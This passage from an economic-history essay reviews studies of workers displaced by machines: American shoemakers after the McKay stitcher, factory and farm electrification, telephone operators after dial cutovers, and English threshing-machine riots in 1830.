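Cockriel compared shoemakers with men in 54 other crafts in the same places, and tested whether the gap between the two groups widened more where exposure to the machine was higher. Comparing only shoemakers in Boston with those in Iowa would not have isolated the machine's effect, because New England was industrializing in other ways and the Civil War began the year the machine came into use. The main sample follows 30,126 shoemakers, 23 percent of the total, from 1860 to 1880.

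By 1870, about 54 percent of shoemakers in the least exposed counties had changed occupation, compared with almost 70 percent in the most exposed. Very few moved away to escape the competition. In counties with McKay stitchers, about 19 percent of the shoemakers of 1860 had gone into shoe factories by 1870, for lower pay, and by 1880 the share had dropped to about 15 percent. Others became labourers or farmers. Shoemakers from the most exposed counties ended up in occupations that paid 2.5 to 4.5 percent less than those of unexposed shoemakers. Among those with at least $100 of property, the most exposed owned about 15 percent less in 1870, a difference equal to 1.3 years of a shoemaker's wages.

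The national totals for the shoe industry, in the money of the day, give a far more cheerful picture:

| Year | Workers | Sales | Average yearly pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1860 | 123,000 | $92 million | $251 |
| 1870 | 87,000 | $98 million | $308 |
| 1880 | 115,000 | $165 million | $360 |

Employment had nearly recovered within twenty years, and average pay had risen by more than 40 percent. But as in the hypothetical ropemakers' town, many of the jobs went to other people. Factory workers were much younger than hand shoemakers, and the age gap grew with each census.

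### The shoemakers' children

Before the McKay stitcher, 29 percent of shoemakers' sons were shoemakers ten years later. In the following decade, the share was 15 percent or less. Many sons in the McKay counties went to work in the shoe factories instead, and they often left, as their fathers did.

The children of the most exposed shoemakers were in occupations that paid up to 7.6 percent less in 1880 and 1900. In 1880 they were also up to 3 percentage points less likely to be full-time students, compared with about 14 percent of other craftsmen's children. Cockriel found a similar gap in counties that had no McKay factories, which suggests that these children weren't leaving school mainly for factory wages. Their families' loss of income is probably part of the reason.

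McKay's machine created few skilled jobs for shoemakers to move up to. In 1870 American shoe firms employed 26 machinists, and McKay's company employed another 58.

The stitcher did help some young people from outside the trade. In the McKay counties in 1860, the typical new shoemaker's father owned 40 percent more property than the fathers of children entering other work. By 1880 the typical new shoe worker's father owned 50 percent less. Boys whose families might not have been able to get them into the craft could now get a factory job.

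### Measuring lifetime losses

Neither country's census recorded pay, so Cockriel estimated lifetime losses from the rate at which men left the craft. The reasoning is that if more people leave an occupation, it has probably become worse relative to the alternatives. In simplified form the model is:

Value of staying = value of the best alternative + ν × ln((1 − p) / p)

Here p is the share who leave, and ν, in years of a shoemaker's wages, measures how strongly workers respond to money. Cockriel puts ν at 1.61 for adults. If half the shoemakers leave, the logarithm is zero and the craft is worth as much as the alternative. If 70 percent leave, the craft is worth about 1.4 years' wages less than the alternative.

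Cockriel applied this method to every county and compared the results with those for other craftsmen. Incumbents lost 0.88 years of wages per unit of exposure, or 2.2 years in the most exposed counties. The dissertation gives two estimates for their children, 0.75 and 0.98 years per unit, which imply a loss of 1.9 to 2.5 years for the most exposed. *Machines Eating Men* (Cockriel 2023), an earlier version, gives 2.5 years. Fathers and children together lost about $65 million, while the machine saved about $95 million in production costs.

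These figures depend on the assumption that the other options open to shoemakers and to other craftsmen did not diverge as exposure rose. They also leave out any harm that reached shoemakers everywhere, because they measure losses relative to unexposed counties. The property losses are firmer evidence because they come from what people reported to the census. The word "permanent" slightly overstates both kinds of evidence, because Cockriel followed the fathers for twenty years and the children for up to forty.

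Even before the machine, in the 1850s, shoemakers in the more exposed places were leaving faster, because Massachusetts firms had begun dividing the work among less skilled workers. When Cockriel excluded Massachusetts, the estimate of extra departures by 1870 fell from 7.6 to 5.0 percentage points per unit of exposure, but the estimated loss of property stayed the same.

### Why the two studies differ

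Poor linking of census records could produce a disagreement like this one. If a program matches John Smith, a bootmaker in 1861, to a different John Smith who was a carpenter in 1871, the data will show a career change that never happened. Such mistakes should be rarer in Britain, where the census recorded a detailed place of birth, than in America, where it recorded only the state or country. But Cockriel's results come from comparing shoemakers with other craftsmen, and false matches would inflate the number of apparent career changes in both groups. The results also held up with two other linking methods, one that ignored family information and one that used family trees. Vipond's findings held under a range of linking rules too.

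*Selection bias encountered in the systematic linking of historical census records* (2020) recommends reweighting linked samples to reduce bias in observable characteristics. Reweighting cannot recover people who vanish from the records, such as an English bootmaker who lost his trade and sailed for America, so the English links may miss some displacement.

Location alone cannot explain the difference between the two countries. In both, a scattered craft gave way to factories in a few districts. English bootmakers mostly kept their work, even though by the logic of Cockriel's measure they should have been more exposed to factory competition than most American bootmakers, since the railway from Northampton to any English county was short by American standards.

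Speed fits the evidence better. Employment in the American shoe industry fell by 29 percent in the 1860s, or more than 3 percent a year, even with the new factory workers included. The count omits the smallest shops, so it probably exaggerates the fall. *Mechanization and Work in the American Shoe Industry* (Mulligan 1981) describes the change from hand workshops to factories in Lynn, Massachusetts, which took about thirty years from 1852. *The transformation of the small master economy* (Brooker) dates the equivalent upheaval among Northampton's small masters to 1887–1914.

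The most useful comparison is between American counties, because the records and methods are the same. In the counties least exposed to cheap factory shoes, shoemakers ended up by 1880 in occupations that paid about as well as those of other craftsmen. Fewer of their sons followed them into the craft, though, and by 1900 this decline was nationwide. This looks much like the English pattern. In the most exposed counties, where factory shoes arrived quickly and in quantity, the fathers lost out as well. Distance mattered in America because it slowed the arrival of this competition.

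Some of the difference may still come from what each researcher could observe. Vipond could see whether a man still called himself a bootmaker but not what he owned, because the British census did not record property. A man who stayed in the trade while his earnings fell, as many handloom weavers had done, would not count as displaced. Cockriel could see what American shoemakers owned in 1860 and 1870. Comparable English records might show losses among men who never left the trade.

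## Electric power in factories and homes, 1880 to 1940

The electric motor could drive the machines of almost any trade, but it took about forty years to make factories much more productive, whereas the McKay stitcher transformed one trade within about ten. Thomas Edison started selling electric power in 1882, and motors were probably driving factory machinery by 1883, but the large rise in output per worker came in the 1920s. The economist Paul David's 1990 article *The Dynamo and the Computer* (a dynamo is an electric generator) made the delay famous at a time when computers also seemed to be doing little for productivity.

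### From one engine to a motor on every machine

In most factories in 1880, a single steam engine or water wheel drove all the machines through a system of shafts and belts described in *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983). The engine turned metal shafts, about three inches thick, that hung from the ceiling and ran the length of each floor. Leather belts carried the motion to shorter shafts and then down to the machines, which had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts. The shafts and belts turned all day, even if only a few machines were in use. If a main shaft broke, every machine in the room stopped, and an engine failure shut down the whole factory.

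Electricity replaced this system in three steps:

1. From the 1880s, some owners swapped the steam engine for a large motor and kept the shafts and belts. At a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, one motor drove 1,200 looms in 1895. The mill could now use power from a dam upriver, but the factory floor was the same as before.
2. From the 1890s, other owners gave each group of machines its own motor and a short shaft, a system called group drive. One department could now work late while the others stood still. Coal use typically fell by 20 to 25 percent.
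3. Unit drive put a motor on each machine and did away with the shafts. A few firms had it before 1900, but it became the usual method only after the First World War.

Factories gained more from rearranging the floor than from cheaper power. Fuel made up 0.5 to 3 percent of a product's cost, so saving a quarter of it lowered costs by less than 1 percent, too little to transform manufacturing. Once machines no longer depended on a shared drive shaft, managers could place them in the order of the work. Removing the belts made room for overhead cranes and better lighting, and a breakdown stopped one machine instead of a whole room. The US Government Printing Office fitted in forty more presses without enlarging its building. Around 1901, manufacturers often reported 20 to 30 percent more output from the same machines and workers. The typical gain was probably smaller, because these were early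 adopters whose results circulated among electrical engineers.

Even so, owners had several reasons to wait. David attributes the delay largely to "the unprofitability of replacing still serviceable manufacturing plants" (quoted in Pethokoukis, 2023, *The dynamo, the computer, and ChatGPT*). A firm gained most by building a new factory around the motors, and few firms would scrap a sound one to do so. A shoe factory in Maine was still turning its line shafts with an electric motor in 1962. David adds that architects and engineers had to work out the new layouts for one kind of factory after another.

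Devine points to equipment costs and power supply as obstacles. Unit drive often needed five to seven times as much motor capacity as group drive, because each motor had to meet the peak demand of its own machine. Toolmakers had designed their lathes for belts, and in 1904 an engineer was still calling for a complete redesign. In 1909 most electrified factories generated their own power, which many small firms could not afford to do. By 1919 electric utilities supplied the power for more than half of motor capacity.

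| Year | Motors' share of power driving factory machines | Output per hour worked (1879 = 100) |
|---|---|---|
| 1899 | under 5% | 146 |
| 1909 | 25% | 167 |
| 1919 | 53% | 187 |
| 1929 | 78% | 322 |

Between 1899 and 1919, electric motors took over half of the work of driving machines, but output per hour rose by only 28 percent. In the next ten years it rose by 72 percent. Most of the gains were therefore still to come in 1919, even though the transition was half over judging by the number of motors. The link between the faster growth and unit drive, in which each machine has its own motor, is partly inferred, since nobody collected national figures on which factories used it. Devine dates the spread of unit drive from engineers' debates, the design of machine tools and the growth of the utilities.

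David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, attribute the 1920s surge in American factory productivity to the end of mass immigration as well as to electricity. Output from a given amount of labour and capital combined grew by less than 1 percent a year for about three decades, then by more than 5 percent a year from 1919 to 1929. Growth sped up in 13 of 14 industry groups, so the cause must have reached nearly all of manufacturing. Both explanations fit. More than a million Europeans a year had arrived in the decade before 1914, until the war and then new laws stopped them. Relative to general prices, hourly industrial wages were 50 to 70 percent higher after 1920 than ten years before, and employers chose workers more carefully and lost fewer of them. Gaggl, Gray and colleagues (2020), in *Does Electricity Drive Structural Transformation?*, cite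 David and Wright for the estimate that electricity accounted for about half of the acceleration.

Factory workers' wages therefore rose strongly about forty years after Edison's first sales, just within the deadline for the claim about living standards. A labour shortage probably caused much of the increase.

### Dangerous wires

At first the public feared that electricity would kill people and burn down buildings. In the 1880s companies strung high-voltage cables for street lighting among the telegraph wires above American cities. In October 1889 a crowd in Manhattan watched John Feeks, a telegraph lineman, die in the wires over a busy street. Edison had a commercial interest in the alarm, because his company sold low-voltage direct current and he was campaigning against the high-voltage alternating current of his rival George Westinghouse. Ike Hoover, an electrician who helped wire the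 White House in 1891, recalled that President Benjamin Harrison's family were afraid to touch the switches.

Much of this danger was real, and people reduced it. New York State had ordered companies to bury their wires in 1884, with little success, and after Feeks's death city workers cut down dangerous lines. Fire insurers wrote wiring rules, and in 1897 insurers, engineers and others agreed on a national electrical code. Underwriters Laboratories, founded in 1894, tested electrical goods for fire risk. In factories, electricity was in one respect safer than the system it replaced, because the holes that carried belts from floor to floor had let fire spread. Devine reports that many manufacturers paid lower fire insurance premiums after they installed group drive.

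Electrification fits the stage models well. People feared electricity at first, rules followed, and the fear faded as the technology spread. Alternating current, which Edison had called too dangerous, became the standard supply.

### Unemployment around 1930

The fear for jobs came about forty years later. In *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930), the British economist John Maynard Keynes wrote that readers would soon hear a great deal about technological unemployment, which he called a "temporary phase of maladjustment". He predicted that living standards in advanced countries would be four to eight times higher in a hundred years, and that people might then work fifteen hours a week. Incomes in Britain and the United States are already within that range, but full-time employees still work more than twice those hours. Keynes did not say how long the maladjustment would last,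 and most stage models have the same omission.

Unemployment in the United States rose from about 3 percent in 1929 to about 25 percent in 1933. Electric motors can hardly explain this rise, because they spread quickly during the 1920s, when unemployment was mostly low, and firms cut back sharply on new equipment after 1929.

The worry began before the slump, however, and had some basis. Keynes gave an early version of the essay as a talk in 1928. According to figures that Devine reproduces, American factory output rose 64 percent between 1919 and 1929 while hours worked fell 5 percent. Even in a boom, factories as a whole provided no extra work for a growing population. By 1937 they were producing 3 percent more than in 1929 with 12 percent fewer hours. The working week had become shorter, so the number of jobs fell less than hours did, but higher productivity must have slowed the return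 to work.

By 1948, factory hours were 33 percent above their 1929 level, even though output per hour had risen by another 39 percent. Hours could not have recovered with demand if machines had permanently replaced the workers who lost their jobs. The mass unemployment therefore resulted from the Depression, though technology probably slowed the recovery in jobs. Many of the hours in 1948 were worked by different people, since a man laid off at 45 in 1930 was 63 by then.

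The fear of losing work to machines persisted as electricity became familiar. It grew when jobs were scarce and returned in the automation scare of the 1960s. The claim that fear comes early and then fades fits the fear of electrocution but not the fear of unemployment.

### Farmers and factory hands in the United States

Gaggl and colleagues compare American counties because national totals cannot separate the effect of electricity from everything else that happened between 1910 and 1940. Power companies built lines where industry was already growing, so a simple comparison of counties would be misleading. The study therefore uses differences in geography. New high-voltage lines made it possible to sell power from remote dams over long distances, so counties near good dam sites got cheap electricity for reasons that had little to do with their factories or farms.

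In the average county, the new lines raised the share of working men who were operatives (semi-skilled machine workers) by 3.5 percentage points and lowered the share who were farmers by 2.9 points. Electricity accounts for about half of the national rise in operatives over these thirty years and a quarter of the fall in farmers. The study leaves out women, few of whom were then in paid work.

A county can change in this way without any farmer leaving the land if farmers' sons take factory jobs. Gaggl, Gray and Morin followed individual workers in a preliminary paper and found that electricity replaced jobs on average but moved farm workers substantially up the earnings distribution. Many farm workers earned more in factories. Craft workers who could make a whole product had the most to lose, because the redesigned factories needed operatives, clerks and managers.

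### Strikes in Sweden

Workers who gain from a technology may also protest. *More Power to the People* (Molinder, Karlsson and Enflo, 2021) studies strikes in 2,470 Swedish parishes in the early twentieth century. The share of parishes connected to a grid rose from less than 5 percent in 1906 to more than 40 percent in 1916. The Swedish state built large hydroelectric plants at waterfalls and joined two of them with a main line, finished in 1921. Parishes between the two plants got early access because of their location, and the paper compares them with the rest of the country.

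Strikes increased after electricity arrived. Molinder and colleagues classify strikes for gains such as higher wages or shorter hours as offensive, and strikes against job losses or wage cuts as defensive. The strikes after electrification were mostly offensive, and they were most common in industries that were hiring. The new jobs were mainly for workers with low or middling skills. Electricity also gave strikers more leverage, because owners who had invested in costly machinery lost more when it stood idle.

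Strikes are an incomplete record of who was hurt, although the contrast with the Luddites is real. As Molinder and colleagues point out, workers whose jobs are disappearing have reason to protest but little chance of winning a strike. A three-horsepower electric motor cost less than an unskilled worker's yearly wage and could do much of the threshing on a farm. A farmhand it replaced had no job to strike from and might have left the parish.

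### Silk weavers in Japan

Records from Fukui, a silk-weaving region on the Sea of Japan, show changes inside individual factories in more detail than historians have for the weavers of Lancashire. *Factory Automation, Labor Demand, and Market Dynamics* (Kawaguchi, Okazaki and Zhu, 2025) uses yearly returns from 1904 to 1914 for 1,317 factories with ten or more workers. Electricity reached the region in these years, and power looms rose from almost none to more than 7,000, while handlooms fell from over 10,000 to about 2,000.

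The researchers compared factories that adopted power looms with others in the same town or village that had not. Before adoption, employment and wages in the two groups had followed similar paths. Afterwards:

- The adopting factories kept their women weavers, about 21 on average.
- They hired one or two more men, mostly as mechanics, on top of the three or so they already had.
- Adult wages rose by about 10 percent compared with those at the other factories.
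- Output per weaver doubled or tripled, because each woman now minded two or more looms, so the owners kept most of the gain.

The number of women employed across the silk industry fell by 20 to 30 percent, mostly because factories closed. Those with low wages and low output could not match the quality of the new cloth or the pay at powered factories. The average town or village had about five silk factories. If each employed twenty women and one closed, a fifth of the women's jobs would disappear, even if every factory with power looms kept all its weavers. A study of only the factories with power looms would have concluded that the looms eliminated no jobs.

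The size of this effect is less certain than its direction. Going from no power looms to full adoption reduced the number of factories in an area by 1.1 in the simplest estimate, and by 2.6 in an estimate that used the opening of new power stations to isolate the effect of electricity. *Factory Automation, Labor Demand, and Local Labor Market* (2024), an earlier version of the study, estimated that women's employment fell by 19 percent in mechanized areas. Some apparent closures may have been factories that shrank below ten workers and dropped out of the returns.

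The returns do not name the weavers, so nobody can say where those from the closed factories went. Most were unmarried, and in 1901 more than 90 percent were under 25 and had been in their jobs for less than five years. Women like these lost jobs they would soon have left anyway, so much of the harm probably fell on younger women who may have lost the chance to be hired.

### Homes and farms

Homes got electricity as slowly as factories did, and unequally. About 3 percent of American homes had electric light around 1900. Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *AI and the Two Margins of Work*, count from 1896, when a power line from Niagara Falls made electricity widely usable. By their count, electric service took 26 years to reach about 40 percent of households, a level the internet reached in five.

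Farm families waited longest for electricity. In the mid-1930s roughly nine in ten city homes had power but only one in ten farms did, because private utilities expected to lose money on long lines to scattered customers. In 1935 the federal government set up the Rural Electrification Administration, which lent money to farmers' cooperatives to build their own lines. Even so, Gaggl and colleagues report that only 33 percent of farms had electricity in 1940, almost sixty years after Edison began selling it, whereas city families had its benefits within forty years.

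On farms that got electricity, it pumped water, ran milking machines and kept chicks warm. It also brought running water, refrigerators and radios into the house. Carl Kitchens and Price Fishback found that crop output and yields rose (cited in Gaggl and colleagues) and that farmers looked for work off the farm less often (cited in Molinder and colleagues).

Before 1940, the first power lines drew men out of farming and into factories. But when power reached the farms themselves, it slowed the decline of the farm population, Joshua Lewis and Edson Severnini found in a study of 2,162 counties between 1930 and 1960. Farm families gained mostly in comfort, and their incomes rose little. The farm population still fell faster between 1940 and 1960 than it had between 1915 and 1940.

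## Telephone operators in the United States, 1920 to 1940

The dial telephone replaced a single job, usually overnight and in one city at a time. Its effect on workers is therefore easier to isolate than that of electric power, which changed many kinds of work at once over several decades. The economists James Feigenbaum and Daniel Gross used the city-by-city changeovers to measure what happened to the women who lost the job and to the younger women who would have taken it up.

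### The job and the dial

In 1915 a telephone caller gave the number to an operator, who plugged a wire into a switchboard to connect the two lines. At busy times an operator who took requests handled 200 to 300 calls an hour. AT&T, which ran most of the country's telephone service, looked for young women with good hearing, neat handwriting and a pleasing voice, and hired no Black operators until after 1940. Former operators recalled that the work paid better than factory jobs. It was exhausting, and up to 40 percent of operators left each year.

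In 1920 about 4 percent of young, white, American-born working women were telephone operators. *Answering the Call of Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2024) estimates that, because turnover was high, nearly 14 percent of white women born in the United States around 1900 did the job at some point.

Almon Strowger, a Kansas City undertaker, invented the automatic switch in 1889, allegedly because the local operator, who was married to a competitor, was diverting his calls. In later dial versions, each turn of the dial sent electrical pulses that moved selectors at the exchange until they reached the right line. AT&T installed its first dial telephones in Norfolk, Virginia, in November 1919. Callers with dial telephones still needed operators for long-distance calls, information and emergencies.

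National figures give little hint of how abrupt the change was:

| Year | Operators in the telephone industry | Share who were white, American-born women aged 16–25 | Switchboard operators in other industries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1910 | 73,000 | 72% | 2,400 |
| 1920 | 135,000 | 69% | 5,700 |
| 1930 | 182,000 | 59% | 23,000 |
| 1940 | 153,000 | 28% | 41,000 |

By 1940, 60 percent of AT&T's telephones had dials, but the total number of operators, including those at hotels, hospitals and large firms, had fallen only about 5 percent in ten years. The bigger change was that the job was now done by older women instead of young ones.

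### One city at a time

Telephone companies spent two or three years preparing for a cutover, their term for the switch to dial. Technicians then cut the wires to the old switchboards and connected the machines within minutes, usually at midnight on a Saturday.

Feigenbaum and Gross used an AT&T list and more than 26,000 newspaper pages to date the cutovers to dial service. They focused on 2,846 cities with 100,000 people or fewer in 1920, because cities of that size usually switched all at once. Of these, 261 had dial service by the 1940 census.

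Feigenbaum and Gross used an event study, which compares places before and after an event with places where it has not happened. Lawrence, Massachusetts, got dial service in December 1924, but Lowell, a similar mill town ten miles away, did not get it until March 1939. In an invented example, 3 percent of young working women in both towns were operators in 1920, and by 1930 the share was 1.5 percent in Lawrence and 3.2 percent in Lowell. If Lawrence would have followed Lowell without the dial, its share would have risen by 0.2 points instead of falling by 1.5, so the estimated effect of the dial is a fall of 1.7 points. Feigenbaum and Gross made this kind of comparison across all the cities and four censuses, allowing for different trends in larger and smaller places.

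The main risk to these results is that AT&T chose cities for the dial where women could easily find other work. But the share of young women in work had been changing at about the same rate in cities about to get the dial as in other cities. Allowing for expected local job growth also did not change the results.

### The next cohorts

After a cutover, the number of young women working as operators immediately fell by 50 to 80 percent and did not recover. This removed 1.5 to 2 percent of all jobs young, white, American-born women held.

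The women's employment rate, about 40 percent, rose by an estimated 0.03 percentage points. It would have fallen by 0.66 points if every lost operator job had left one more woman out of work. The data narrowly fail to rule out a fall that large at the usual level of statistical significance. Marriage and school attendance rates did not change detectably either.

Other work grew by almost exactly as much as operating shrank:

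| Job | Change in share of young working women, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Telephone operator | −1.51 |
| Restaurant worker | +0.81 |
| Typist, stenographer or secretary | +0.52 |
| Beauty parlour worker | +0.12 |
| Office machine operator | +0.05 |

The quality of the new jobs varied with age. Women aged 21 to 25 moved about equally into restaurant work and secretarial work, and the secretarial jobs paid about the same as telephone operating. Those aged 16 to 20 went mostly into restaurant work, and the typical pay of their occupations fell by about 2 percent. The claim that later cohorts are no worse off therefore nearly holds here, with a small loss for the youngest.

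### The women at the switchboards

Feigenbaum and Gross also followed individual operators from one census to the next. Marriage usually changed a woman's surname, which makes operators, like women bootmakers, hard to trace. To link their records, Feigenbaum and Gross used FamilySearch, a genealogy site where people build family trees and attach census records to their relatives. Descendants who knew a woman's maiden and married names had already linked her records there.

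About a third of the operators had a page on the site, and about half of those pages linked to the next census. Feigenbaum and Gross compared the resulting sample of some 27,000 women with other working women of similar age and family circumstances from the same neighbourhoods. They reweighted the sample to make it more representative, but it probably still under-represents women without descendants, who would include some of the career operators with the most to lose.

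The table shows how a cutover affected operators ten years after the census that first recorded them. The pay figures compare the typical earnings of women's occupations, because the census did not ask about individual wages until 1940.

| Outcome ten years later | All ages | 16–20 | 21–25 | 26 and over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Still an operator in the telephone industry | −8 points | −5 points | −8 points | −12 points |
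| Working at all | −4 points | −3 points* | −3 points* | −7.5 points |
| Typical pay of occupation, if working | −6% | −6% | −7% | −3%* |

\* Too imprecise to distinguish from no effect.

These averages look small because most operators left the switchboard within ten years anyway. Without a cutover, roughly a quarter of them would still have been operators, and dial switching displaced a third of that quarter. If all the harm fell on the displaced women, nearly half of them were out of paid work a decade later, as were more than half of those over 25.

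Ten years later, most of the younger operators had left paid work whether or not their city had switched to dial service, and the switch had a small and uncertain effect on their employment. Those still working tended to be in worse-paid occupations because of the switch. The older women who were still working showed no clear loss of pay, possibly because those with the poorest prospects had stopped working. Few displaced operators found other jobs with the telephone companies or at private switchboards.

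Feigenbaum and Gross cite a small survey by the federal Women's Bureau of 78 displaced operators in two cities. A year after being displaced, 18 were working for the telephone company again and 33 had jobs elsewhere, in shops, offices and factories. Many had been unemployed in between, and many were earning less.

The claim that displaced workers find comparable work was wrong for telephone operators, as it was for American shoemakers. English bootmakers could stay in their trade because the machines spread slowly. Dial service also spread slowly across the country, but that did little to help an operator whose exchange switched overnight.

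### Why the work reappeared

Employment among later cohorts may have held steady because young women accepted lower wages. Feigenbaum and Gross found no sign of this in the 1940 census, but with only 72 cutovers, they could not rule out a wage change of 10 percent in either direction. The women probably did not push other workers out of offices and restaurants, since their share of those jobs stayed the same.

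The dial created few jobs for women, and nearly all the technicians who maintained the equipment were men. It did little to make other businesses more productive, since it saved less than an hour and a half a year per business telephone, and telephone companies often raised their rates when they introduced it. Feigenbaum and Gross also checked whether electrification or motor vehicles had arrived at the same time, and found that the numbers of electricians, mechanics and truck drivers did not change around the cutovers to dial.

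Feigenbaum and Gross favour the remaining explanation, which comes from a theory by the economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo. It holds that when a machine makes a group of workers easier to hire, employers have a reason to find new uses for them. For example, a doctor who had competed with the telephone company for staff could now hire a stenographer to take patient notes. Most of the growth in secretarial work after cutovers did come in local industries that had not previously employed typists or secretaries. The working-paper version (Feigenbaum and Gross 2020) also reports that newspaper advertisements for typists and waitresses rose by about 20 percent after cutovers, though those for secretaries and stenographers did not.

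The evidence for new work is weaker for restaurants, because waitressing did not spread into new industries in the same way. White-collar work grew nationally from about 20 percent of women's non-farm jobs in 1900 to nearly 50 percent in 1950. Comparing cities removes that national trend from the estimates, but the trend may have helped each city absorb the women.

### Where it did not reappear

In cities with a lot of manufacturing, young women's employment did fall after a cutover. Factories there employed mostly men, so these cities were probably less likely to create office and service jobs for women.

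Employment also fell more where the Great Depression was deeper, which Feigenbaum and Gross measured by the drop in local retail sales between 1929 and 1933. Employers with too few customers have little reason to create new kinds of work for typists, however many are looking for jobs. The later cohorts in these cities were worse off, even though the technology was the same.

### Ninety years to finish

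AT&T removed its last manual exchange in June 1978, on Santa Catalina Island in California, nearly ninety years after Strowger's invention. Feigenbaum and Gross (2021) give two main reasons for the delay in *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation*.

Almost every other part of the telephone business depended on the operators, who timed calls, wrote billing tickets and helped callers who had the wrong number. The dial required new telephones, directories and accounting methods. Callers were also used to asking for an exchange by name, which they could not dial until AT&T put letters beside the digits.

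In Feigenbaum and Gross's model, automating call switching alone saves α/2 in each activity that uses it, such as billing. If the activity still works in the old way, the company also loses β, the benefit of having switching and the activity match. Changing only the switching therefore pays only if α/2 is greater than β. Otherwise the company has to change everything together, which costs more and may not be worthwhile until the machines improve.

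The second reason is size. A network with N subscribers has N(N − 1)/2 possible connections, so a town with 1,000 subscribers has about half a million and a city with 45,000 has just over a billion. The manual system worked well enough in small towns but was becoming unworkable in big cities. AT&T warned in a 1930 memo that it would soon need most of the available young women as operators. By 1940, 98 percent of the fifty largest cities in the sample had at least some dial service, but only 7 percent of those outside the top 500 did.

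AT&T was a regulated monopoly, which could also have slowed its switch to automatic exchanges. In Britain and Australia, where state postal services ran the telephones, the last manual exchange closed 64 and 79 years, respectively, after the first automatic one opened. American regulation was therefore not the only cause of slow adoption, although neither case shows how fast competing companies would have automated.

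### Headlines, unions and Congress

Local newspapers often covered the fate of the operators when they announced a cutover. The *Hartford Daily Courant* wrote in 1930 that dials would replace 500 "phone girls", and a syndicated article in 1932 was headlined "Telephone Dial Usurps Jobs". Other coverage was more cheerful, such as a 1925 *Indianapolis Star* report that 25 of the city's 250 displaced operators were about to marry, headlined "Cupid Beats Out Old Man Hunger". In the census records, younger operators were no more likely to marry after a cutover, and any increase among older ones was small and uncertain.

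The operators had little bargaining power. Company unions replaced their independent unions in the early 1920s, before most cutovers to dial service. Cities where operators had unionized by 1920 were somewhat more likely to get dial service by 1940, though the link is weak in some estimates. Telephone companies asked local businesses to help find work for the women.

Worry about mechanization lasted as long as telephone exchanges kept converting to dial service. At congressional hearings in 1940, where representatives of the operators' unions faced AT&T executives, the witness Rose Sullivan predicted that telephone service would be completely mechanized "in a few years". Full mechanization took until 1978.

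Feigenbaum found little sign of a policy response. His Broadstreet blog post, *Adjusting to Automation*, cites a 1956 congressional report on automation whose main recommendation was in effect to hope for an economy strong enough to absorb displaced workers. The operators' experience partly supports that advice, since later cohorts did well in cities where the economy held up. The advice would have been much less help to a woman of 40 who had spent twenty years at a switchboard.

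## Farm machines, from threshing to cotton picking

Machines displaced far more workers in farming than in telephone exchanges, shoemaking or weaving. In 1910 more than 11 million people worked on American farms, nearly a third of all workers. By 1970 about 3.5 million did, or 4 percent. Farm workers seldom had other employers nearby, so those who lost work to a machine could protest, leave, or stay and get poorer. Economists have studied protest most closely among English labourers in 1830, and migration among Black cotton workers in the American South.

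### Threshing machines and Captain Swing

Threshing separates grain from its husks. English labourers did it by hand with wooden flails in winter, when farms had little other work, and earned up to half their winter income from it. Andrew Meikle invented a threshing machine in 1786. The early machines were expensive and unreliable and spread slowly until about 1810. Horse-driven machines raised output per worker fivefold, and water-driven ones raised it tenfold. The machines created hardly any skilled work, since women and boys could run them.

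The riots began in Kent in August 1830 and spread to 45 counties, with more than 3,000 incidents. Labourers set fires, attacked officials and sent farmers threatening letters signed by "Captain Swing", a fictional leader like Ned Ludd. By the end of the year they had attacked 514 threshing machines. The government sent in the army, and a special commission passed 252 death sentences. The authorities carried out 19 of them.

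All this happened 44 years after Meikle's invention and about 20 years after farmers started buying the machines in large numbers, which counts against the claim that fear comes early and fades. But the machines were only one of several grievances. The harvest had been poor, Irish migrants were competing for work, and news of revolutions in France and Belgium had arrived. Landowners had also enclosed much of the common land where labourers used to keep a cow or a few sheep.

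In *Rage against the Machines* (2020), Caprettini and Voth tested how much threshing machines contributed to riots. They searched 60 regional newspapers for advertisements that mentioned the machines, such as notices of farms for sale, and added those listed in official farming surveys. Across 9,674 parishes, the probability of a riot was 26.1 percent in parishes with a recorded machine and 13.6 percent elsewhere.

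That comparison could mislead. Farmers who expected trouble may have avoided buying machines, which would hide part of the effect, and parishes with machines may have been more restless for other reasons. Caprettini and Voth therefore compared parishes by soil type. Early threshing machines were profitable only for wheat, and British farmers preferred to grow wheat on light soils because heavy clay was hard to work. Parishes entirely on heavy soil had about half as many machines as parishes with no heavy soil. The two kinds of parish were alike in other respects, including population density, spending on poor relief, share of land under cereals and record of unrest before 1830. In 1830 the heavy-soil parishes had about half as many riots, most likely because they had fewer machines.

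The size of the effect is much less certain. Caprettini and Voth estimate that each extra machine attributable to a parish's soil led to about 6.4 more riots. Taken literally, this estimate implies that the roughly 600 machines on record caused some 3,800 riots, more than the country had. The likely explanation is that many machines went unrecorded. Rioters attacked threshing machines in 320 parishes, but only 36 of these had any advertisement for one, so each recorded machine probably stands for several others.

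In the half of parishes closer to a manufacturing town, the link between machines and riots was a third as strong as in the more distant half, probably because labourers there could leave for other work instead of rioting. The link was stronger where landowners had enclosed more of the land. Caprettini and Voth call both results suggestive, because the soil comparison becomes too weak when they split the parishes into smaller groups.

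Machine breaking may also have worked, at least for a while. The historian Eric Hobsbawm wrote in 1952 that threshing machines never came back on the old scale after the riots. *Rage Against the Machines* (Voth and Caprettini 2017, revised 2019), an earlier draft by the same economists, supports his view. It measures adoption by counting advertisements for threshing and mowing machines in eight sample years between 1832 and 1853. Among parishes within 35 kilometres of an attack on a threshing machine, one at an average distance adopted 42 percent more of the machines than one that had an attack. In a separate comparison, a parish 32 kilometres from a riot, the average distance in that comparison, had a third more inventors with patents than a parish that had a riot. The published article leaves these results out. Farmers near the riots may also have become reluctant to advertise their machines,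 which would exaggerate the difference in adoption.

Many farmers agreed to a minimum wage during the riots. The economists Toke Aidt and Raphaël Franck argue that the unrest helped to pass the Reform Act of 1832, which gave more men the vote. Few farm labourers gained the vote then, and most had to wait until 1884. The first reform to affect them was the New Poor Law of 1834, which made poor relief harsher.

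### Tractors

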